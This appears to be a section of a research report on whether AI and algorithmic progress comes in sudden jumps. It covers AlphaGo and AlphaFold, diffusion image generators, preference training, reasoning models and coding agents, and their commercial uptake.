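Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He suspected that someone could pick, in hindsight, whichever unit made the jump seem predictable, and asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. Moving from strong amateur to top professional level in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, however many stones it represented. He also doubted that the earlier programs had earned their amateur rank under normal conditions.

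Christiano replied that he used "stone" only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo, and that the graph of past progress predated AlphaGo. He then calculated in Elo that the final system, which he called AlphaZero, stood about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. At the past rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the system was 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, also allowed for the way a program's games against its own earlier versions exaggerate its gains, and arrived at seven to nine years. In a later note he settled on about ten, all things considered.

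He was right that nobody had invented the trend after the event, but the estimate nearly doubled when he reworked it. It also depends on the assumed past rate of progress. At 230 points a year, or one stone on DeepMind's scale, the same 3,200 points would be about 14 years of progress, and the lead would be nine years before any correction for hardware.

A ten-year lead would barely qualify as a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. However, the lead built up over several versions and two years of heavy investment. The 2015 version of AlphaGo was much closer to the trend, at least by Christiano's figures.

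### Why Go produced no industry

DeepMind never sold AlphaGo and retired it from competition in 2017. Small companies and individual programmers had sold Go software for years, but by 2012 Go programs could already beat most potential buyers, so one that could beat the world champion was worth little more to those buyers.

Free programs soon met the limited demand for Go software. The best known, KataGo, appeared in 2019 and needed a small fraction of the computing power that earlier self-play programs used for training. Professionals and amateurs now routinely study with such programs. Google has found some internal uses for AlphaGo's successors. One successor, MuZero, reduced the data needed to send a test set of YouTube videos by about 4%, which is useful to a company of Google's size but did not create a new market.

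### From a chain of amino acids to a shape

Better protein predictions had more obvious buyers than better Go programs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, and it folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have tried since the 1970s to calculate the shape from the sequence. They can't try every shape, because a chain of 100 amino acids with three possible positions each has more than 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

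Comparing related proteins makes their shapes easier to predict. Humans, mice and fish often have versions of the same protein, with similar shapes but slightly different sequences. Suppose a positively charged link at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 57, and the attraction holds the protein together. A mutation that reverses only one of the charges would probably damage the protein, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If a computer lines up thousands of related sequences and finds two positions that change together, they are probably neighbours in the folded shape.

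Correlations can mislead because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also vary together without touching. By 2011 researchers had statistical methods that could separate direct contacts from these indirect correlations and predict the rough shapes of some proteins with many known relatives. Neural networks then improved these predictions. Between the 2014 and 2016 contests, before DeepMind entered, the best group's share of correct contact predictions rose from 27% to 47%.

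### The main parts of AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of links, then ran a separate calculation to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2, in 2020, trained a single network to go all the way to the shape:

1. Search the databases for related sequences and line them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position. If the shape of a similar protein is already known, add that too.
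2. Set up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, or 10,000 entries for a chain of 100 links.
3. Run both tables through 48 blocks of layers, which update each table using the other. The blocks use attention, the Transformer's method of calculating which items matter to each other. They also compare positions in threes. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C.
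4. Turn the tables into a shape. The network treats each link as a separate rigid piece and calculates how to shift and rotate it into place.
5. Feed the result back in and repeat, usually three times. The network also gives a confidence score for each link.

Because the parts form one network, training can adjust every weight to reduce the error in the final shape, including the weights that process the related sequences. In the 2018 system, the distance network was trained only to predict distances accurately.

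AlphaFold 2's large gain in accuracy came from many improvements that worked together, not from a single algorithmic trick. When DeepMind removed the system's components one at a time, most removals lowered accuracy by only a few points.

### AlphaFold at the CASP contests

The field had an unusually good test in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years since 1994, research groups have tried to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet released. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of amino acids placed within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For example, percentages of 40, 70, 90 and 100 give a score of 75.

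These are the best groups' median scores on the hardest proteins, which have no similar protein of known shape:

| Contest | Score |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | Roughly 30 to 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | About 59 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

If scores had been rising by about one point a year up to 2016, the 2018 result was a discontinuity of about 17 years and the 2020 result was one of about 26 years. If the two years from 2016 to 2018 set the trend, progress was already 9.5 points a year and AlphaFold 2 was only about one year ahead. Neither baseline is satisfactory, because the first includes years when almost nothing worked and the second counts DeepMind's 2018 jump as part of the trend. The mix of proteins also changes from contest to contest.

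The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi accounted for the recent improvement and judged that the 2018 result represented about two contests' worth of progress in one, a lead of two years. Comparisons within each contest also suggest that AlphaFold 2 was the larger advance. In 2018 AlphaFold predicted 24 of 43 hard targets to a high standard, while the next best group predicted 14. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ångström, compared with 2.8 for its nearest rival. AlphaFold 2's predictions were often about as good as laboratory results.

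### Other people's data and DeepMind's effort

AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had deposited since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Reproducing them would cost about $17 billion, at the commonly quoted figure of about $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold 2 also used public databases containing more than two billion protein sequences. These remained essential after training, because accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

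AlphaFold's rivals could all use the same data, so the data cannot explain the size of AlphaFold's lead. Computing power explains less than it did in Go. The final training run used the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 graphics cards for a few weeks, which was expensive for a university group but not prohibitively so.

DeepMind could pay for a large team of machine-learning specialists and biologists to work full time on one system, with enough computing power to test many designs. Others caught up quickly once they knew roughly how the system worked. David Baker's group at the University of Washington had only outline descriptions of AlphaFold 2 when it built RoseTTAFold, which approached the same accuracy by the summer of 2021. The design therefore mattered more than the scale, but DeepMind's effort probably brought the design forward by several years. The academic field had around a hundred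 competing groups, was improving fast by 2016, and would presumably have found something similar eventually.

### What scientists use AlphaFold for

AlphaFold 2 became scientifically useful almost at once. DeepMind published its code in July 2021 and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* reports that the database has over 3.4 million users in 190 countries, and that in March 2026 it added millions of complexes, which are groups of proteins that fit together. Researchers have used the predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops.

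A prediction takes minutes or hours and gives researchers a starting point for experiments, but it does not replace all of them. In 2020 John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem, but he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that several related problems remain open. For example, researchers still struggle to predict the different shapes many proteins take as they work, or how other molecules will bind to them, and drug designers need to know both.

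AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the predictions to DNA, RNA and possible drugs. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though the database and prediction server remain available. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in California, released a free model, ESMFold2, and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. Its makers say ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on complexes of interacting proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes the field as "increasingly crowded", with both free and proprietary models improving very quickly.

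### Billions from investors, little from customers

The AlphaFold database is free, so its millions of users are little evidence of what anyone would pay for it. The clearest commercial test is Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company founded in 2021 to design drugs by building on AlphaFold.

Isomorphic had no turnover in 2023 and lost £60 million, as Sifted (2024) reported from its accounts. In January 2024 it announced agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024). Most of that money depends on future success, and BioPharma Dive put the upfront payments at more than $82 million, under 3% of the total.

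Investors have provided far more money. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, then $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the last two were the largest investments in any biotechnology company in 2026. The upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis equal about 1% of the $7.7 billion total. Later partners have presumably added to revenue, and the drug company MSD became a partner in November 2026, but no public figures suggest that customers yet cover the company's costs. The funding is evidence of high expectations but doesn't establish commercial viability.

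The drugs are also late. In July 2025 Isomorphic's then president, Colin Murdoch, said the company was preparing to treat its first trial patients (Beaney, 2025, *Isomorphic Labs prepares to launch trials for AI-designed drugs*). In January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected the first trials by the end of the year. But in early November its current president, Max Jaderberg, said the work was still preclinical (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). Isomorphic Labs (2026) describes its preclinical results as positive but gives no date for a trial.

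Any eventual revenue would be only partly due to AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs now uses a newer system, IsoDDE, which it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. If that improvement holds up in practice, it suggests that AlphaFold 3 still fell well short for this purpose.

Other companies' drugs are further along, but they are weak evidence for AlphaFold. No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Nimbus designed it using physics simulations and machine learning before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2. Insilico Medicine provided more direct evidence in 2023, when it reported using an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that binds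 to a liver-cancer target. It made only seven compounds in the first round, but the result was an early lead, still far from a treatment.

Predicting a shape also speeds up only an early part of drug development. The whole process can take 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, but that the advantage may not last. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of those pass the third, so only about six or seven in every 100 get through all three. The phases together take roughly two to seven years, so even if Isomorphic starts a trial early in 2027, it is unlikely to have a drug on sale before 2029.

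## 2020 to 2026: image generators, chat assistants and reasoning models

Unlike AlphaFold, which has millions of users but few paying customers, image generators, chat assistants and coding agents found paying customers within months of launch. By late 2026, chat and coding were each earning billions of dollars a year. People often credit each product to one important method: latent diffusion for images, training on human preferences for chat, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers for the reasoning models behind coding agents. But machine learning was already a crowded field by then, and only the reasoning models made a clear jump in test scores.

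### From adversarial networks to diffusion

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in Montreal introduced generative adversarial networks, which became the leading way to make realistic pictures. One network turns random numbers into a picture, and a second estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Training adjusts the first network to fool the second, and the second to avoid mistakes. By 2019 these systems could produce convincing portraits of people who don't exist. But training was unstable, and the first network often ended up making only a few kinds of picture that fooled the second. The method did best on narrow subjects such as faces.

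Diffusion replaces the contest with a simpler task, removing noise. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley proposed it in 2015, and a Berkeley group made it work well in 2020. It works like this:

1. Mix a training picture with a known amount of random noise.
2. Give the network the noisy picture, and train it to predict the noise. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the true noise.
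3. To make a new picture, start from pure noise, remove a little of the predicted noise, and repeat 25 to 1,000 times.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and the noise value is −1. Multiplying them by 0.8 and 0.6 and adding the results gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the program can recover the original brightness: (−0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. When there is a lot of noise, many pictures are possible and the prediction is a blurry average of them, so the program removes only a little noise at a time.

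Every training example has a right answer, so training is stable and copes with varied pictures, but both training and generating pictures take a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted that training the most powerful diffusion models often took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is roughly $11,000 to $72,000. A company could easily afford this, but a university group could not afford to do it many times. Making 50,000 pictures took about five days on a newer card, or nearly nine seconds each.

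### Compressing the picture first

Most of the numbers in a digital picture describe fine texture that people barely notice. Latent diffusion, which Rombach and his colleagues in Munich and Heidelberg introduced, removes this detail before diffusion, which takes the most computation. An encoder network compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder network turns the grid back into a picture. The diffusion network works only on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

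A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. A typical compressed version contains 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The network controls the image's content by using attention to relate each part of the compressed grid to the words of a written request.

The measured savings were much smaller than 48-fold. In a test on filling gaps in photographs, Rombach and colleagues compared ordinary diffusion with a version that compressed the data 16-fold. The compressed version trained 2.9 times as fast, and it generated small pictures 3.7 times as fast and larger ones 4.9 times as fast. The speedup was smaller than the compression probably because both networks had the same number of weights, so the compressed version did more work on each value. Training was slow with little or no compression, but shrinking each side of the picture 32-fold lost too much detail.

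Costs fell more than picture quality improved. A common measure of quality compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. On ImageNet pictures, the best adversarial network scored 6.95 in 2018, the best ordinary diffusion system scored 3.85 in 2021, and latent diffusion scored 3.60 later that year. When generating pictures from captions, latent diffusion with 1.45 billion weights scored 12.6, about the same as an OpenAI system with 6 billion.

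Few of the components were new. Other groups had already trained generators on compressed pictures, and one had combined compression with diffusion. The Munich group's main contributions were to compress more gently and to train the compressor separately, so that other projects could reuse it. A commercial product also needed a very large set of captioned pictures, which LAION, a German non-profit, supplied by indexing billions of them on the web.

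### The image generators of 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and began selling credits for it in July, at $15 for 460 pictures, or about three cents each. Midjourney, a small company in San Francisco, opened its subscription service to the public the same month. In August the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a version of latent diffusion that anyone could download and run on a good gaming computer. Training it took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time, which the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, valued at about $600,000.

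Customers appeared almost at once. Midjourney's founder said in August 2022 that the company was already profitable, and its 2023 revenue was reportedly about $200 million. Lensa, a phone app that used Stable Diffusion to make portraits, earned millions of dollars within weeks in late 2022. Stability AI did badly, partly because it had given away its main product. In the first quarter of 2024 it reportedly lost more than $30 million on revenue of less than $5 million.

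Latent diffusion did not open the market alone. DALL-E 2, which used diffusion without this kind of compression, went on sale a month before Stable Diffusion came out, at three cents a picture, which customers could already afford. Compression mainly let people use the technology without going through a large company. Without compression, there would probably still have been a market in 2022, but with fewer sellers. Most large chat assistants now make pictures, so image generation is often one feature of a broader subscription.

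### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion weights, became available to selected customers in 2020. It could write fluent text, but it was trained only to continue the text it was given. A request for a poem about frogs might produce more requests for poems, because on the web such a line could come from a list of exercises. Customers had to write their request as the beginning of a document that would naturally contain the answer.

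Training on human preferences makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, with 40 contractors supplying the examples and judgements:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
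2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 further requests, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

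The reward model converts the scores of two answers, a and b, into the probability that people will prefer the first: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. Ranking is useful because people can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write a good one.

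### A preference for the smaller model

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. The computation per word is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the smaller model also cost less than a hundredth as much to run. Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When asked to work from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

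Preference training may not match a 135-fold increase in size for every purpose. The raters judged the quality that the training was meant to improve, using requests from customers who were already using an earlier InstructGPT. On some standard reading and translation tests, preference training made the model slightly worse unless OpenAI mixed in some of the original training.

Better prompts could also achieve much of the gain. When GPT-3 was given examples of how to follow instructions, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, closing about half the gap on a log-odds scale. However, ordinary customers didn't want to write such prompts, and preference training made them unnecessary.

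Imitating the contractors' answers accounts for some of the rest. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model that had completed only step 1, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. The later steps therefore made a clear difference, but they were not new in 2022. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI had used the method to improve summaries by 2020.

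### Why ChatGPT sold when GPT-3 did not

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes GPT-3 as "a niche product" that brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free chat assistant trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, on November 30, 2022. A million people signed up within five days, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. The company's revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023, more than ten times GPT-3's annual revenue.

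Preference training alone can't explain the timing. OpenAI had sold developers access to InstructGPT, a preference-trained model, since January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, without seeing similar growth. Customers had to use InstructGPT through a programming interface or a test page aimed at developers. ChatGPT was free to try, needed no setup and kept earlier messages in context.

A free chat window wasn't enough on its own either. In August 2022 Meta launched BlenderBot 3, a free web chatbot with 175 billion weights, trained mainly on example conversations, but it attracted little lasting interest. This suggests that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, though the comparison is imperfect because BlenderBot was open only to people in the United States and was weaker in other ways.

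A market also existed before either change. Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write marketing copy, reportedly had revenue of $45 million in 2021. Its hand-written templates turned a customer's few words into a suitable prompt, doing some of what preference training later did for everyone.

ChatGPT most likely caught on because preference training made the model good enough for people without technical skills, and the free chat window let them try it. Google had a capable chatbot in internal use, and Anthropic had trained the first version of its assistant Claude by the summer of 2022, so a similar product would probably have reached the public within a year or so without ChatGPT.

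### Rewarding answers a computer can check

Human judgement is expensive, and a model trained on it can learn to write answers that look good but are wrong. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning models, released in September 2024, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a working method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

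DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning. The training repeated these steps:

1. Give the model 32 questions, and have it write 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning before the answer.
2. Check each attempt automatically, by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running a program on test cases. Reward correct answers, and add a reward for using the required layout.
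3. Subtract the average reward for that question from each attempt's reward, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts with positive results become more likely and the others less likely. Limit each change, so that one batch can't alter the model too much.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring layout, each earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = 1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it scores 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

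This resembles how AlphaGo learned from wins and losses. The reward depends on the result, so nobody has to specify which steps are good. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. It also used the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. When it answered each question 16 times and submitted the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Training took 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. Part of the improvement came suddenly at round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

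R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The company made DeepSeek-R1, the version it released, by adding thousands of readable examples and further training, including some on human preferences. It valued the computing time for all the reasoning training at $294,000, about 5% of what it had spent on the underlying language model.

The method did less on its own than its low cost might suggest. If the original model had never solved a problem, it would have received no useful reward, and a weaker model from a few years earlier would have had few successes to learn from. The method also depended on large collections of problems with known answers, and on the earlier finding that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps.

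### What reasoning training was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated a compute-equivalent gain of around ten, meaning that reasoning methods reached the same performance with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, found the compute at which the curve matched the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute the original model had used. On graduate-level science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1 was about nine.

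Epoch AI's estimates ranged from one to 100 across models and tests, and it warned that even this range was uncertain, partly because OpenAI hasn't confirmed which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The central estimate is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these tests.

Some of the gain in training is offset by higher costs in use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, and a further 10 to 20 times as much in its extended reasoning mode. The researchers estimated that reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally to its gain. A customer who pays by the word therefore pays more for the better answer.

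The gain also varied by task. Reasoning models far exceeded the earlier trend in contest mathematics, but barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The method seems to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check. These include programming, for which companies already paid high wages.

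### From reasoning models to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit the files in a project and run the tests. It uses any error messages to decide what to change, and repeats until the tests pass. The test results can also provide rewards in training, much as correct answers do in mathematics.

Programmers were paying for AI help before reasoning models existed. GitHub began selling Copilot, which suggests the next few lines of code, for $10 a month in June 2022. Cursor, an editor built around language models, reached sales of about $100 million a year by January 2025, largely with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. The first reasoning models didn't transform programming. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which was roughly the same as Claude 3.5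 Sonnet.

Developers then applied reinforcement learning to longer programming tasks. As part of this shift, OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model, so GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic's best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% in October 2024 to 62% in February 2025, 73% in May, 77% in September and 81% in November.

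Sales rose much more abruptly than these scores. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025, and OpenAI launched a competing agent, Codex, at about the same time. Claude Code's sales developed as follows, with each figure extrapolated from recent sales to a full year:

| Date | Annual rate of sales |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion |
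| End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion |
| August 10, 2026 | $15.1 billion |

Anthropic published the February figure when it announced a fundraising round. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, argues that such figures deserve some trust because lying to investors would be securities fraud. The figures from March onwards are weaker evidence because they come from 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news article that relied on the data firm TickerTrends for at least the summer estimates. The article also reported that Codex had reached 20 million weekly users and was growing faster than Claude Code.

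The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures identifies Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the turning point. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that traffic from agents tripled in the week after the release on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. By autumn, agents accounted for 80% of the text processed there. Yet Opus 4.5 was only four points ahead of Anthropic's previous best on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had also cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds, which made long tasks much cheaper.

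You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around that time, as ChatGPT had three years earlier. This is plausible because a modest improvement in accuracy at each step can change how people use an agent. An agent that makes a mistake every few steps needs constant supervision. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, and a programmer can leave it to work alone.

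### How much customers pay for coding agents

Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI coding tools reached $34 billion in 2026, 7.7 times the previous year's total. Claude Code and Codex accounted for $24 billion of this, up from about $1 billion. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a large estimate, though it based the figure on a survey of nearly 400 business decision-makers as well as its own market analysis. The $24 billion is probably an annual rate, since the figures above suggest Claude Code earned far too little for the two products to have collected that much by September.

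Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, attributes the two companies' 70% share partly to the cost of switching once a team has built its tests and review process around one product. But sales of rival coding tools also grew, nearly tripling to about $10 billion.

Anthropic's accounts give firmer figures, but only for the whole company. Its filing for a stock-market listing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

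The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Third-quarter costs included unusually expensive short-term computing and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Customers therefore pay roughly what it costs to run the entire company, including research on future models. Coding agents probably meet this report's standard of commercial viability, though Anthropic hasn't published Claude Code's costs separately.

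Demand for coding agents may grow further. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, found that only about two in ten organisations were extending their use of coding agents beyond trials. Nearly a third had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools.

### Jumps and thresholds in crowded fields

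Reasoning models come closest to a sudden technical advance. They brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, or about 1.4 years of growth at the usual fivefold annual rate. This fits the jump of about ten months that o1-mini produced on Epoch AI's index. The jump was much larger on contest mathematics alone.

The faster progress that followed may also have other causes. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, although the date is approximate. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete began to increase 40% faster in October 2024.

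Latent diffusion produced a smaller jump in cost. Its three- to fivefold saving would equal two to three years of progress if image generation had been getting cheaper as fast as image classification did after AlexNet. Its image quality was close to the existing trend. ChatGPT looks more like a case of crossing a threshold, helped by a better way of reaching the public. Coding agents fit both patterns. Reasoning training sped up progress, but sales took off more than a year later, when the agents became reliable enough to work with little supervision.

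None of these methods came from a niche field, judging by the number of researchers. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia were all working on image generation by 2021, although "High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" reports training most of its models on a single graphics card. Several of the world's richest companies were building language models before ChatGPT, and by 2024 they were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. In 2020, however, all three products had small markets or none, so a market can evidently appear abruptly even when many researchers already work in the field.

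The approximate dates are:

| | Diffusion for images | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 2015; latent version, 2021 | 2017 | January 2025, for DeepSeek's method |
| First advantage over the existing method | 2021 | 2020 for summaries; 2022 for general requests | September 2024 |
| First paid use | Mid-2022 | Early 2022 | September 2024 |
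| Wide paid use | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Adoption lag | About 8 years; 2 for the latent version | About 6 years | Less than a year |

The lag for reasoning models was short partly because of secrecy. OpenAI was already selling access to o1-preview when DeepSeek published its own method. OpenAI could also add the new models to a subscription that millions of people already had, which helped shorten the lag.

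## How often algorithms and technologies jump: surveys from 2013 to 2021

The fast Fourier transform, AlexNet and ChatGPT are famous because something dramatic happened. These cases show what a jump can look like, but not how common jumps are, because few people write about an algorithm that gets 10% better every year.

This bias can affect policy documents. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, objected that this single case might not be typical. Grace thought it had very likely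 been chosen for its large speed-up.

### Grace's six domains

Grace's 2013 survey, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, collected whatever measurements existed in six areas:

| Area | Measure | Typical progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | Time to solve the same problems | 5 to 15% less each year |
| Chess and Go | Elo points; handicap stones | About 50 points a year; about one stone a year |
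| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 more digits a year |
| Physics simulations | Effective computing speed | About half from software |
| Operations research | Time to solve planning problems | Speed roughly doubled each year in the best-documented case |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Shrinking gains |

Her main finding was that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. If faster computers made a task 1,000 times quicker, better algorithms made it a further 30 to 1,000 times quicker. Progress was also fairly smooth from year to year.

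Chess was a partial exception. On one rating list, almost all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 appeared. Yet Grace reported in 2020 that the jump put chess only about four years ahead of its trend.

Grace warned that her sources had selection problems. The physics figures came from a report arguing for large simulations, so its writers had a reason to choose impressive examples. She trusted contests more because the organisers pick the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be. But researchers may still improve what a contest measures faster than the qualities users care about.

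AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated her estimate "with low confidence" and noted that nobody had updated it for the recent progress in machine learning. The machine learning part of the 2013 survey became outdated fastest, since the survey came out only a year after AlexNet.

### Smooth averages of uneven problems

The SAT data show how smooth progress can hide jumps. Grace compared 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. For each problem, she divided the best later time by the best earlier time, then averaged the ratios, so that a one-second problem counted as much as a one-hour problem. The average was 0.65, so solving times fell by 35% in two years, or 19% a year, a little faster than the range in her summary.

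The ratios for individual problems were spread almost evenly between zero and one, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than one second.

A longer record from João Marques-Silva, co-inventor of GRASP, contains sharper jumps. Solvers from 1994, 1996 and 1998 each failed to solve one problem within 3,000 seconds, but a 2001 solver took 2.9 seconds. Another problem was still unsolved in 2008. Marques-Silva chose these problems to illustrate fast progress, so we can't infer from them how common such jumps are.

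Averaging can turn many jumps into a smooth curve. Suppose each of 100 problems becomes 1,000 times faster to solve in one jump at some point over 20 years. If five problems jump each year, the average speed (the geometric mean) rises by a steady 41% a year, even though no individual problem improves gradually.

Integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many ships to send or which factories to close. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, on the same 1,892 real problems and identical computers. Multiplying the gains between versions gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000-fold, all from better software.

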